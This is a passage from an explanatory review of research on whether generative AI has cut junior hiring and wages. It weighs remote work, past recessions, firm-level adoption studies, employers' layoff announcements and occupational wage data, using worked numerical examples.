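Another test is to compare young people with and without degrees, since both AI and a problem with higher education should have hurt graduates more. The Economic Policy Institute compared their unemployment rates, which leave out people who have stopped looking for work. Ozimek and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, instead used the employment rate, the share of everyone in an age group who has a job.

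For example, suppose that out of 100 young people, 80 have jobs and 10 are looking for one. The unemployment rate is 10 ÷ 90, or 11.1%. If five workers lose their jobs and start looking, and five of the original job seekers stop looking, the number of unemployed is still 10, but the labour force shrinks to 85. The unemployment rate rises only from 11.1% to 11.8%, while the employment rate falls from 80% to 75%.

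Ozimek and Goldschlag found that young people without degrees had given up looking for work more often than graduates had. Employment rates fell for both groups at ages 22 to 25, and slightly more for those without degrees. Leaving out students made little difference. Some jobs that don't need a degree are exposed to AI, but customer service representatives made up only 2.7% of young workers in 2018–21 and data entry clerks 0.2%, too few to explain a decline across the whole age group.

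A graduate who can't find work as an analyst might take a job in a shop that would otherwise have gone to someone without a degree. AI could therefore hurt young people whose work it can't do. But graduate underemployment has hardly changed, which suggests that this is not happening on a large scale. Something other than AI is probably holding back young people in general. The Stanford finding about which jobs they have lost needs a separate explanation.

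### Remote work

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) think remote work is a better explanation than AI. A firm that hires a beginner has to pay her wage, and training her also takes up her colleagues' time. Suppose a junior employee produces $40 of work an hour but needs 15 minutes of help from a senior colleague whose time is worth $60 an hour. The help uses $15 of the colleague's time, so she adds $25. If helping her over video calls takes 20 minutes instead, she adds only $20. At a wage of $22 an hour, hiring her is profitable only if she works in the office. Beginners may also learn more slowly at home, which makes them less valuable to the firm later. Lambert and Schindler cite research finding that software engineers received 18.3% more feedback when they sat near their colleagues.

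One study covered 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Jobs that people can do from home are mostly the same ones that AI can do. The correlation between the ranking of jobs by how well they can be done from home and the ranking by how well AI can do them is 0.77. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

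When measured separately, AI and remote work seem equally harmful to beginners. Lambert and Schindler compare construction carpenters, whose work can move online much less than average, with financial analysts, whose work can move online much more. By 2025, a difference of this size in exposure to either AI or remote work was associated with a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they included both in the same estimate, the remote work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

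When two measures are this similar, a statistical analysis can attribute the effect of the less accurate one to the more accurate one. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and concluded that it could produce their result only if the AI scores were implausibly inaccurate. They also found that firms that had actually offered remote or hybrid work in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors than other firms with a similar mix of occupations.

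When Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same measure of remote work on their payroll data, their gap shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the young share of new hires. The results may differ because the online career profiles Lambert and Schindler used are less complete than payrolls. Lambert and Schindler also define juniors by the seniority of the job, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues define them by age.

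The most informative jobs are those exposed to AI or remote work but not both. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks have high AI exposure but mostly can't work from home. The Stanford researchers find that, among jobs that can't be done remotely, employment of young workers also grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher. Remote work is unlikely to have directly caused this slower growth. But AI is not an obvious cause either, because only 8% of receptionists and 18% of bank tellers in the worker survey described earlier used AI at work.

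Timing is also a problem for the remote-work explanation. Offices emptied in 2020, but junior hiring began to fall only in early 2022, as Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out. The 2021 hiring boom may have hidden remote work's effect for a while.

Remote work and AI may also have combined to cause the decline. Forked Lightning suggests that the pandemic split junior office jobs into separate, machine-readable routine tasks, which were easier to hand to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite earlier research showing that firms with remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later. If so, adjusting for remote work may remove part of AI's effect, as adjusting for education may.

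### How earlier downturns compare

Young people usually suffer most when hiring is weak, as it has been across the economy. Meng and Chen asked whether exposed jobs had seen a similar decline after earlier recessions, when generative AI did not exist. They used a triple difference, in which each term is the logarithm of a group's employment:

R = (log young exposed − log young other) − (log older exposed − log older other)

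With logarithms, subtracting one number from another measures their ratio, so groups of very different sizes can be compared. A fall in R is a relative loss for young workers in exposed jobs. For example:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed jobs | 100 | 90 |
| Young, other jobs | 100 | 108 |
| Older, exposed jobs | 100 | 102 |
| Older, other jobs | 100 | 105 |

R is zero at the start because all the groups are equal. Afterwards, the ratio of exposed to other jobs is 90 ÷ 108 = 0.833 for young workers and 102 ÷ 105 = 0.971 for older workers, so R is log 0.833 − log 0.971 = −0.153. Converted back from logs, this is a 14% fall in the young workers' ratio relative to the older workers' ratio.

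Meng and Chen applied this to the QWI in the 21 states whose data go back far enough. They compared workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44 and used the same list of exposed industries throughout. The recent figures run from the year before ChatGPT's release to the end of 2025.

| Change in log employment | After 2001 | After 2008 | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
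| Young, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Older, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Older, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| Triple difference | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

The recent triple difference is almost the same as in the two earlier periods. Ordinary recessions have twice produced a large relative loss among young workers in exposed industries, so such a loss is not a distinctive sign of AI.

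The main difference is that employment of older workers in exposed industries did not fall this time. It grew by about 2%, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change, whereas it fell by about 7% in both earlier periods. This seems consistent with AI, which might replace beginners and leave experienced staff in place, but older workers in other industries also did much better than in the earlier periods, because there has been no recession. Compared with them, older workers in exposed industries did slightly worse this time.

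The recent figure is harder to explain as a normal cyclical effect because there was no recession. Meng and Chen calculated the triple difference for 30 other three-year periods between 2004 and 2019, leaving out the Great Recession. Nearly all the results were between −0.084 and +0.083. The recent fall is about twice as large as the worst of these, so young workers in exposed industries have had a recession-like decline while the rest of the economy grew. AI could have caused that, but so could a slump confined to office work.

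Differences between whole sectors may matter more than AI exposure. Meng and Chen shuffled the exposure scores at random among industries to see how often chance would produce such a large gap. Shuffling across the whole economy almost never produced one, but about 12% of shuffles within broad sectors, such as finance or manufacturing, did. The evidence that exposed industries did worse than others in their own sector is therefore weak.

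### Less agreement in the household survey

Meng and Chen also used the CPS, which records people's occupations. In that survey, the triple difference was close to zero until mid-2025, then averaged −0.127 from July 2025 to September 2026. The late start fits AI better than it fits the interest rate rises of 2022, although the survey is too small to rule out a moderate decline before mid-2025. Young people's employment in exposed occupations stayed level while their employment in other occupations grew by about 8%.

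The estimate depends heavily on the method. It was −0.127 using national totals, but shrank to −0.020 and was no longer significant when Meng and Chen gave equal weight to every combination of occupation, state and month. Suppose the number of young programmers in California falls from 1,000 to 800, while nine other groups stay at ten workers each. Total employment falls by 18%, but the equally weighted average decline across the ten groups is only 2%.

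National totals better measure how many jobs young people have lost relative to others. The equal-weight method shows whether the decline is widespread, and in the CPS it does not seem to be. However, this method leaves out any combination with nobody in the survey. If a small state loses its last young web developers, that combination drops out of the calculation instead of counting as a loss. In the much larger QWI, the two methods produce similar estimates, −0.156 and −0.162, so the decline there is not confined to a few large groups.

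How much of the recent net loss is explained by reduced hiring also depends on how researchers count hires. If they count only hires who are still employed when the quarter ends, fewer hires explain about 60% of the loss. If they also count people who start and leave within the quarter, each of whom is both a hire and a separation, fewer hires explain only about 20%, and separations explain the rest. The first method also gives about 60% for the period after 2001. The finding of reduced hiring is therefore less certain than it seems, and the pattern is not unique to AI.

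Meng and Chen also checked the CPS for the Stanford finding that employment of young workers fell most where people use Claude to automate tasks. They found a small difference in the same direction, but it was well within the margin of error. A similar difference existed between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The survey is too small to disprove the Stanford result, but it doesn't confirm it.

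### Technology that spreads in a slump

Even if a downturn started the decline, technology may still have contributed to it. In the past, firms have often replaced workers with technology mainly during recessions. *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (Jaimovich and Siu, 2020) found that essentially all of the losses in routine, middle-skill jobs over 35 years came during downturns. The jobs did not return afterwards, which accounts for the slow recovery of total employment after recent recessions. *The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* supports these findings using a different method. It finds that the behaviour of both routine and other jobs changed around 1990, and that without these changes employment would have recovered much more strongly after the next three recessions.

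This timing could be a coincidence, or recessions might destroy such jobs for reasons unrelated to technology. Hershbein and Kahn (2018) provide a stronger test in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* by comparing cities. The same technology was available everywhere, but the Great Recession hit some cities harder. Employers in those cities raised the skill requirements in their job advertisements more, and the requirements stayed higher until at least the end of 2015, years after the recession ended. Cities and firms with larger increases also tended to invest more in equipment. The increases were largest in routine office jobs.

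Firms can reorganise more easily in a slump because they lose fewer sales when they take people off their normal work to install new software. A firm that has already stopped hiring can also find out how well it manages with fewer people. The Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?* quotes Hershbein and Kahn's warning that many people can find their skills losing value at the same time.

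Something similar may have happened since 2022. A firm might have stopped hiring graduates because borrowing had become expensive, then found in 2024 that its experienced staff could cover the work with AI. This would fit both the early fall in job advertisements and the later decline within firms. But the earlier studies are about recessions, and the United States has not had one since 2020, so the comparison holds only if a long hiring slowdown affects firms the same way.

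When two causes reinforce each other, their shares need not add up to 100%. Here is an invented firm's yearly intake of graduates:

| | Low interest rates | High interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 8 |
| With AI | 9 | 5 |

The firm hires five fewer graduates when it faces both high rates and AI. It would hire four more if rates were low, or three more without AI. So it is correct to attribute four of the lost jobs to high rates and three to AI, even though that adds up to more than five, because some of the jobs are lost only when the firm faces both.

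AI could also reduce hiring by making employers unsure what work they will need people to do. An employer who does not know what a junior analyst's job will involve in two years may put off filling it. The Economic Innovation Group's *Smells Like Teen Unemployment* stresses that this is different from AI replacing young workers' tasks, and that AI is only one of several sources of uncertainty. If uncertainty is the cause, hiring should recover once employers know what they need, whereas jobs may not come back if AI is already doing the work.

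## What happens in firms that adopt AI, and what do employers say?

Suppose two insurers employ the same kinds of clerks, borrow at the same interest rate and grew equally fast during the pandemic. In 2023 one gives its staff AI tools and the other doesn't. A study that ranks occupations by exposure to AI treats the two firms alike, because it scores what AI could do in a job. A study of adoption can check whether the first insurer then hired fewer young clerks than the second. If both cut back equally, interest rates or a slump in office work would be more likely causes than AI.

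Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this approach promising but warn of several problems. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so adopters may already have been growing faster or slower than other firms. Researchers can rarely see what AI a firm uses. A firm that stops hiring because it expects to use AI later will look like a non-adopter that cut back for some other reason. Adopters may also take customers from their rivals, which changes employment at both.

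### American firms that hired fewer juniors

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) is the broadest study, covering 281,111 American firms and about 65 million workers, whose LinkedIn profiles were tracked from 2015 to early 2025. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm advertised at least one job for someone to bring generative AI into its own work. Of nearly 200 million advertisements, about 603,000 contained a term such as "ChatGPT" or "prompt engineering", and an AI model classified 131,845 of those as fitting the definition. These advertisements came from 10,433 firms, which make up 3.7% of the firms in the sample but 16% of the jobs.

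Until the end of 2022, junior employment followed the same path at firms that adopted AI as at other firms. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and kept doing so. An average adopter has 546 employees, about 41% of them junior, so a 9% fall means roughly 20 fewer junior jobs per firm.

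As in the payroll data, the cause was slower hiring. Juniors became less likely to leave firms that adopted AI than to leave other firms, but hiring fell by much more than departures did. Graduates of mid-ranking universities were affected most, and those from the most and least prestigious ones were affected less.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, which removes the effect of anything that hurts a firm's whole workforce. The gap was again about 9%. At adopters, junior jobs in highly exposed occupations shrank by about 7% relative to those in the least exposed ones, measured against the same difference at other firms. Senior jobs did not shrink in this way. Adopters also dropped tasks that AI can do from their job advertisements for juniors, but not from those for seniors. This last result is only borderline significant, but it is consistent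 with AI having taken over some of the work.

The timing is less convincing. The decline began in the first quarter of 2023, but before then only about 30 firms a month had posted their first qualifying advertisement. At that rate, fewer than 5% of the eventual adopters had posted one by the end of 2022. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that ChatGPT changed what firms expected. A firm that thinks software will soon do a junior's work may prefer not to hire one now rather than dismiss someone later. If firms overestimated AI, the jobs may come back. A slump in information and professional services, which include more than half of the adopters, could also have started the decline early.

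To deal with this, the researchers compared all jobs with others in the same broad industry, and the fall remained. They also lined firms up by the date of their first qualifying advertisement. Junior employment showed no significant difference in the two years before that date, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after two years. This is better evidence that AI caused the fall, because the firms adopted at different times and no single shock would match all their dates. But the timing fits poorly with the explanation based on expectations. If firms had stopped hiring in early 2023 because of what they expected from AI, junior employment at those that first advertised in 2024 should have fallen before they advertised.

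### No difference between Danish employers

In Denmark, young people's employment has also fallen in several occupations exposed to AI, including software development, customer support and marketing. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) finds that their employment fell about as much at employers that had not adopted AI chatbots as at those that had.

In late 2024, the researchers surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces, asking whether they used chatbots at work and whether their employer encouraged it. The respondents worked in 11 occupations exposed to AI, from accountants to teachers. The researchers then linked the answers to official monthly records of everyone employed at those workplaces, including people who had since left.

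Early-career workers held about 8% of the jobs in these occupations before ChatGPT. By December 2024 their share had fallen by about 0.6 percentage points. The estimates rule out a fall of more than a third of a point as a result of an employer encouraging chatbots. About 43% of workplaces did so, which means that adoption explains at most

0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points

or less than a quarter of the national decline. Total hours worked did not change by more than 2% either way. Employers that also supplied their own chatbot and trained staff to use it showed no effect, even though 28% of workers there used chatbots every day.

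The Danish result is precise enough to conflict with the American one. If Danish adopters had lost 9% of their early-career workers, the early-career share of 8% would have fallen by about 0.7 points, twice the largest fall consistent with the data.

Chatbots did change what people did at work. Among users, 85% spent the time they saved on other tasks. At workplaces with an AI initiative, 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8% elsewhere. Users were also more likely to have moved into a new occupation, especially IT support. Chatbots may make such moves easier, since a newcomer to a help desk can ask one what an error message means. Or people who have just changed jobs may turn to chatbots because they need more help.

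The study has two weaknesses as a test of AI's effect on young workers. Its employment records end in December 2024, before firms used agents widely. And workers used AI even at firms that had not adopted it. Where the employer did nothing to support chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one at work, though only 7% did so daily. Humlum and Vestergaard also accept that firms may have frozen hiring in anticipation of AI, which a comparison of adopters with other firms would not show.

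### Copilot and the hiring of programmers

Licence records for GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant, show adoption more clearly than advertisements or surveys do, because the seller knows who bought it and when. Two studies that used these records reached opposite conclusions.

Matthew Baird and colleagues at LinkedIn and GitHub report in *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* that firms with Copilot were 3–5% more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month than similar firms without it. Entry-level hires drove the increase. New recruits listed about 5% more skills other than programming, such as communication and project management, and no fewer coding skills.

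The study covers about 26,000 firms from 2018 to 2024, according to Amor's *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, an interview with Mar Carpanelli, one of the researchers. The effects were larger at firms where more staff used Copilot. The team also checked share prices and found no sign that adopters had been doing better financially. Carpanelli still thinks the increase is partly due to early adopters tending to be richer and more technically advanced.

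The measure can mislead because it counts months with at least one hire. Suppose a firm used to hire 12 graduates every September and now hires one in March and one in September. The chance that it hires a graduate in a given month has doubled, but its annual intake has fallen from 12 to two.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) counts hires at 5,425 firms from 2021 to June 2025. The firms are large customers of GitHub's main product for managing code, which is not an AI tool. In a simple comparison, firms had 1.8% more software engineers relative to other firms after adopting Copilot, which gives much the same impression as Baird's study. But the adopters had already been expanding their software teams before they bought Copilot.

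To get around this, Raymond and Dillon used the dates when firms reviewed their existing GitHub contracts. Firms had set these dates before Copilot for businesses went on sale in early 2023. A review gave GitHub's sales staff a chance to offer Copilot, so a bank with a review in February tended to get it sooner than a similar bank with one in November. The date had nothing to do with how fast either bank was growing, so the comparison is close to an experiment.

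A review raised the chance that a firm had Copilot a year later by 19.3 percentage points. It also lowered the logarithm of technical hiring by 0.087. If the whole fall came from firms that bought Copilot because of the review, the effect on those firms was

−0.087 ÷ 0.193 = −0.45

Converted from logs, this is a 36% fall in hiring, with a likely range of 3% to 65%. The study therefore gives good evidence that hiring fell, but little evidence of how much. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 45%, with an even wider range. The researchers found no change in hiring for systems and infrastructure jobs, which involve less coding, or in the rate at which technical staff left.

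The method assumes that a contract review affects hiring only through Copilot. If managers also used reviews to cut technology budgets, the estimated effect of Copilot would include the effect of those cuts. Hiring of accountants and financial analysts at the same firms did not change, which is evidence against general budget cuts but does not rule out cuts confined to software teams. The estimate also applies only to firms whose decision to buy Copilot depended on the date of a review. Firms that would have bought it at once may have responded differently.

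Both teams have ties to the seller, since Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and LinkedIn. The fall in hiring is the more credible of the two results, because the contract dates deal with the main reason to doubt a simple comparison. Raymond and Dillon point out that people one firm did not hire may have gone to another, so the fall does not mean that 36% of these programmers became unemployed. They also found no detectable change in the number of technical staff after a year.

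### Job advertisements

Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, compared a large database of online vacancies with the Census Bureau's survey of AI use. They found no reduction in total job advertisements at firms or in industries that use AI more. They conclude that AI did not contribute even modestly to the national slowdown in job advertising after the pandemic recovery.

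This is strong evidence against a broad effect, but it could easily miss a narrow one. Suppose a firm advertises 100 jobs a year, eight of them for junior analysts and programmers. If AI leads the firm to halve those eight, its total falls by only 4%, and four extra vacancies for experienced staff would leave the total unchanged. Liu and Webber say their results do not rule out losses in particular occupations.

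Liberty Street Economics compared job advertisements for occupations more and less exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release and found little sign of a distinct fall caused by AI. This evidence is also inconclusive, because the test ranks jobs by exposure and so mixes firms that use AI with firms that don't.

### Sweden, France and job protection

In Sweden, as in the American payroll records, the fall in employment is concentrated among the young, but the gap between more and less exposed occupations is smaller. Lodefalk and colleagues compared occupations within the same employers. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's summary of the study, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations has fallen about 5.5% relative to less exposed ones since ChatGPT's release, while employment of those over 50 has risen slightly. According to ProMarket, nearly all of the change comes from hiring,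 and the change in separations is about a quarter as large.

Swedish law helps to explain that. When an employer has too many staff, it generally protects those who have been there longest, a principle known as last in, first out. A firm with ten clerks that needs only nine can wait until someone leaves and not replace them, which means one less opening for a newcomer. If it can't wait, it normally has to dismiss the clerk who arrived most recently, who is often young. Either way, the number of young clerks falls and the older ones stay, whether the firm needs fewer clerks because of AI or because it has lost customers.

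A gap between younger and older workers is therefore weaker evidence of an AI effect in Sweden than in a country without such rules. Meng and Chen note that Lodefalk and colleagues consider seniority protection an alternative explanation and don't treat the age pattern alone as proof. Comparing exposed occupations with others at the same employer helps, since the rules cover both, but the rules would still turn any fall in demand for office work, whatever its cause, into a loss for younger workers.

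In France, Palladino and colleagues studied permanent contracts, which usually protect workers more than temporary ones. According to Meng and Chen, the study found that employers in jobs highly exposed to AI both hired fewer young people and ended fewer of their contracts. Job protection could explain this pattern if firms that can't easily dismiss people hire more cautiously. But hiring and separations have both slowed in the United States too, where dismissal is easy, so the pattern can occur without strict rules. Neither the Swedish nor the French comparison identifies which employers use AI.

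Humlum and Vestergaard describe hiring and firing costs in Denmark as low and similar to those in the United States. Danish employers could therefore have changed their workforce, so job protection does not explain the lack of an effect there.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What counts as adoption | Data end | Result at adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Advertising a job to bring in generative AI | March 2025 | Junior employment 9% lower |
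| Humlum and Vestergaard | Employer encourages chatbots | December 2024 | No change in early-career share |
| Baird and colleagues | Copilot licences | 2024 | Software engineer hired in 3–5% more months |
| Raymond and Dillon | At least one Copilot licence | June 2025 | Technical hiring 36% lower |
| Liu and Webber | Reported use in a Census survey | Not comparable | No fall in total advertisements |

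The definitions cover very different firms. An employer can encourage staff to use chatbots with one email, but a firm that recruits a specialist to build AI into its systems has committed money and probably plans to change how people work. The second kind of firm is rare and tends to be large. By the end of 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, almost 6% of firms had mentioned AI in at least one job advert, but half of the 1% of firms that advertise the most jobs had done so. AI could therefore have reduced junior hiring at the few American firms that reorganised around it, but not at the many Danish workplaces that allowed or encouraged its use.

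However, the Danish workplaces with training and their own chatbots showed no effect either. Their staff may have used the tools mostly to help with existing work. The occupations studied also include teachers, whose numbers depend more on how many children there are than on how quickly teachers work.

Counting firms that use AI as non-adopters also shrinks the estimates. Suppose AI reduces junior jobs by 10% wherever staff use it. If all the adopters and 40% of the comparison firms use it, junior jobs fall by 10% among adopters and 4% in the comparison group, so the measured gap is six points instead of ten. This probably matters most for the American résumé study, where a firm counts as a non-adopter if it never advertised for a specialist, even if all its employees use ChatGPT.

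Programming may differ from other occupations. Coding assistants arrived early, programmers use them heavily, and the fall in hiring after contract reviews occurred only in jobs with a lot of coding. The Danish study found no effect on software developers, but its estimates for single occupations are too imprecise to rule out a moderate fall.

The studies make it likely that AI has reduced junior hiring at some firms, especially of programmers, but they do not justify applying their estimates to every exposed job. None of the four firm-level studies with employment or hiring data goes beyond mid-2025, so they measure the effects of chatbots and early coding assistants. Carpanelli told Amor that the newer agents may shift demand towards senior engineers, and that the finding of increased hiring should be re-examined.

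### What managers report and predict

Most executives see little effect on jobs so far. Humlum and Vestergaard report that a survey of firms in four countries by Yotzov and colleagues found only limited perceived effects on employment. Executives are well placed to know about a mass layoff, but they may not know that six department heads each decided to hire one fewer graduate.

The New York Fed surveyed businesses in its region about staffing in August 2025. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?*, very few had laid anyone off because of AI, and firms were more likely to retrain existing staff than to lay them off. HR Dive reports that some firms had cut back hiring because of AI, while others had hired people with AI skills. These answers are consistent with the studies that find slower hiring and few extra departures.

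Managers' forecasts have been much less reliable. A handful of firms in the 2025 survey expected to lay people off because of AI, but HR Dive notes that about the same share had expected to do so a year earlier and very few did. Managers in other surveys have predicted far more layoffs. In one from April 2024, which Hosseini and Lichtinger cite, 78% of 804 American hiring managers expected to lay off recent graduates because of AI, but nothing close to that has happened.

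### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of the job cuts American employers announce, along with the reasons they give.

| | All announced cuts | Cuts blamed on AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 4.7% |
| November 2025 | 71,321 | 6,280 | 8.8% |
| March 2026 | about 61,000 | 15,341 | 25% |

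The totals for 2025 come from BenefitsPRO (2025), and the November figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* gives the figures for March 2026, when AI was the most commonly cited reason for job cuts for the first time in this comparison.

The rise in AI's share of job cuts exaggerates the growth in cuts blamed on AI. AI's share in March was more than five times its share in the first 11 months of 2025, but the number of cuts blamed on AI was about three times the earlier monthly average of 5,000. The rest of the rise in the share came from a fall in other cuts. Employers announced fewer cuts in the first quarter of 2026 than in any first quarter since 2022, partly because the large federal layoffs of early 2025 were over. If total cuts in March had matched the 2025 monthly average of about 106,000,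 AI's share would have been 14%.

The numbers are also small compared with the whole workforce. The cuts blamed on AI from January to November 2025 equal about one job in every 3,000. Even if March's figure were repeated every month for a year, the total would be about 184,000 jobs, or 0.1% of employment. Monthly figures are volatile too, because one large company's announcement can make up much of a month's total.

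### What a stated reason is worth

A company that blames AI for layoffs may mean that AI now does the work, that it expects AI to do the work soon, or that it needs money to spend on AI. Suppose a technology company cuts 1,000 jobs that each cost $150,000 a year and spends the $150 million in annual savings on chips. AI is part of the reason for those cuts, but it has not taken over anyone's tasks. If investors lost interest in AI and the company stopped buying chips, it could afford to hire again.

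Firms often have more than one motive for cutting jobs. Paoli (2025) reports that companies announced 153,074 cuts in October 2025 as they looked to lower costs and make room for AI. When a firm has two reasons, the one it announces may depend on its audience. Investors may prefer to hear that a firm is becoming more efficient than that its sales are weak or that it hired too many people in 2021. A firm that sells AI has a further motive, because cutting its own staff advertises the product.

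Other firms have reasons to avoid mentioning AI, since customers and remaining staff may resent being told that software has replaced people. Employers can use a vaguer term such as "restructuring", which they gave as the reason for 128,255 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2025, more than twice as many as they blamed on AI. The term doesn't explain why a company restructured, so some of those cuts could also involve AI. The count of cuts blamed on AI may therefore be too high or too low, and nobody knows by how much.

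An employer's claim that AI caused layoffs is more convincing when other evidence supports it. If a firm puts an AI system on its phone lines, then cuts its customer service staff and still answers as many calls as before, AI probably replaced those workers. The claim is doubtful when a firm cuts staff in every department while its revenue falls.

Layoff announcements also leave out hiring decisions, through which AI seems to affect young people most. If 100 of a firm's 1,000 employees leave in a year and it replaces only 70 of them, it shrinks to 970 employees with no layoffs to announce. The 30 people it would otherwise have hired don't know that they missed out on a job.

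Losses of this kind could be larger than the ones employers announce. If every adopter in the American résumé study fell short by 20 junior jobs, the total would be about 200,000, nearly four times the cuts employers blamed on AI from January to November 2025. The comparison is very rough, since it assumes that AI caused the whole shortfall, and many of the people affected will have found work elsewhere. Meng and Chen argue that separating these responses requires employers' records of whom they hired, which leavers they replaced and whose jobs they ended, and a measure of AI use from before those decisions.

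## Has AI lowered pay in the jobs most exposed to it?

Real wages have fallen across the US economy in 2026, mainly because prices rose. If AI were a major cause, pay should have weakened most in the jobs where AI can do most of the work. Studies disagree on whether this has happened. US payroll and Danish earnings records show almost no effect on pay, but an analysis of official US wage data finds that pay in highly exposed office jobs has fallen about 5% behind.

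### What payroll records show

Young workers' employment in exposed jobs has fallen well behind, but their pay has not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared annual base pay, adjusted for inflation, and found that it had changed by similar amounts at every age and level of AI exposure. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, and not only for young workers. Starting pay for young recruits had no clear relationship with exposure, while for older recruits it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. These differences are small compared with the gap of about 20 percentage points in young workers' employment.

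Base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime, commission, tips and company shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs that AI can do. Suppose a programmer gets a $150,000 salary and $50,000 in shares. If her employer halves the shares, her total pay falls by 12.5%, but her base pay stays the same.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that using a chatbot at work has not changed earnings in Denmark by more than 2% in either direction since ChatGPT came out. They found no effect even among people who used chatbots daily or reported saving more than an hour a day. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than non-users whose employers did not, and other users earned about 4% more, but these gaps existed before ChatGPT.

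Comparing users with non-users would miss a fall in pay that hit both groups, so Humlum and Vestergaard also checked the 11 exposed occupations as a whole. They found that these occupations' share of all Danish earnings held steady at about 20%.

The Danish premium for users is a reason to be cautious about other figures. Smith (2026), in *The AI wage premium hit 62%*, reports an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that employers pay 62% more for roles that explicitly call for AI skills. Those roles might have paid well anyway. Economists had a similar argument about computers. Computer users earned more in the 1980s, largely because better-paid people were more likely to have a computer.

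### How missing juniors raise average pay

Wage data cover only people who have jobs. A graduate whom nobody hires earns nothing, but she doesn't enter the average as a zero. Here is a firm that hires four fewer juniors than usual:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors on $60,000 | 20 | 16 |
| Seniors on $120,000 | 80 | 80 |
| Total pay | $10.80 million | $10.56 million |
| Average pay | $108,000 | $110,000 |

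Average pay has risen 1.9%, even though nobody got a raise and the firm spends 2.2% less on wages. If the firm had also cut everyone's pay by 1.8%, the average would have stayed at $108,000.

This makes industry averages hard to interpret. In a Dallas Fed article, *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis finds that average weekly pay in computer systems design has risen 16.7% since autumn 2022, compared with 7.5% nationally. Employment in the industry fell 5% over the same period. If its workforce resembled the firm above and all the lost jobs were junior ones, losing them would raise average pay by 2.3%, about a quarter of the 9.2-point gap. Replacing juniors with seniors would raise it further. Even so, pay in this industry is unlikely to have collapsed.

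Comparing the pay of people who stay in the same job avoids this problem because it follows the same individuals, but comparing the pay of new hires does not. If firms now take only the strongest graduates, starting pay can hold up even though any given graduate would get a lower offer than before. Pay for software developers aged 22 to 25 grew faster than pay for older developers for a while after ChatGPT's release, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may have cut hiring mostly among their lower-paid engineers.

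### Studies that find lower pay

In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) find that pay fell in exposed jobs but employment did not, which is nearly the reverse of the Stanford result. They studied industries that consist mostly of office work, such as information, finance and professional services. Using the government's occupational wage survey, they compared occupations within the same industry and year, and accounted for remote work. By 2025, median pay in an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure had fallen 4.9% relative to pay in one at the 10th.

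The same comparison shows larger falls in online data that run to June 2026, with advertised pay down 8.7% and starting pay down 10.8%. The starting pay figures are less reliable because the data company Revelio estimates many of them from details such as job title, employer and location. Starting pay fell about 7.5% in junior positions and 3.2% in mid-level ones, with no clear change in senior ones. It also fell for juniors over 40, so the fall seems to depend more on seniority than on age.

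Azar and colleagues think employers have gained bargaining power because workers have fewer outside offers. In highly exposed jobs, the share of workers who moved straight to another job each year fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level. Moves into long spells without work did not increase.

A slump in office hiring would also reduce outside offers, so the researchers compared firms and cities within a single occupation. They could do this because one official occupation can cover several specialised jobs, and the mix varies from firm to firm. The results held, which makes an occupation-wide slump a less likely explanation. But the fall in the official data was larger in 2024, at 6.7%, than in 2025, when people were using AI more.

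*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) also finds lower pay without job losses. Edlich and Slok, who work for the asset manager Apollo, measured exposure by how much people use Claude for an occupation's tasks. After 2023, real wages grew 6.7 percentage points less in highly exposed occupations than in those with low exposure. This evidence is weak because only 11 of the 321 occupations counted as highly exposed (Fortune, 2026).

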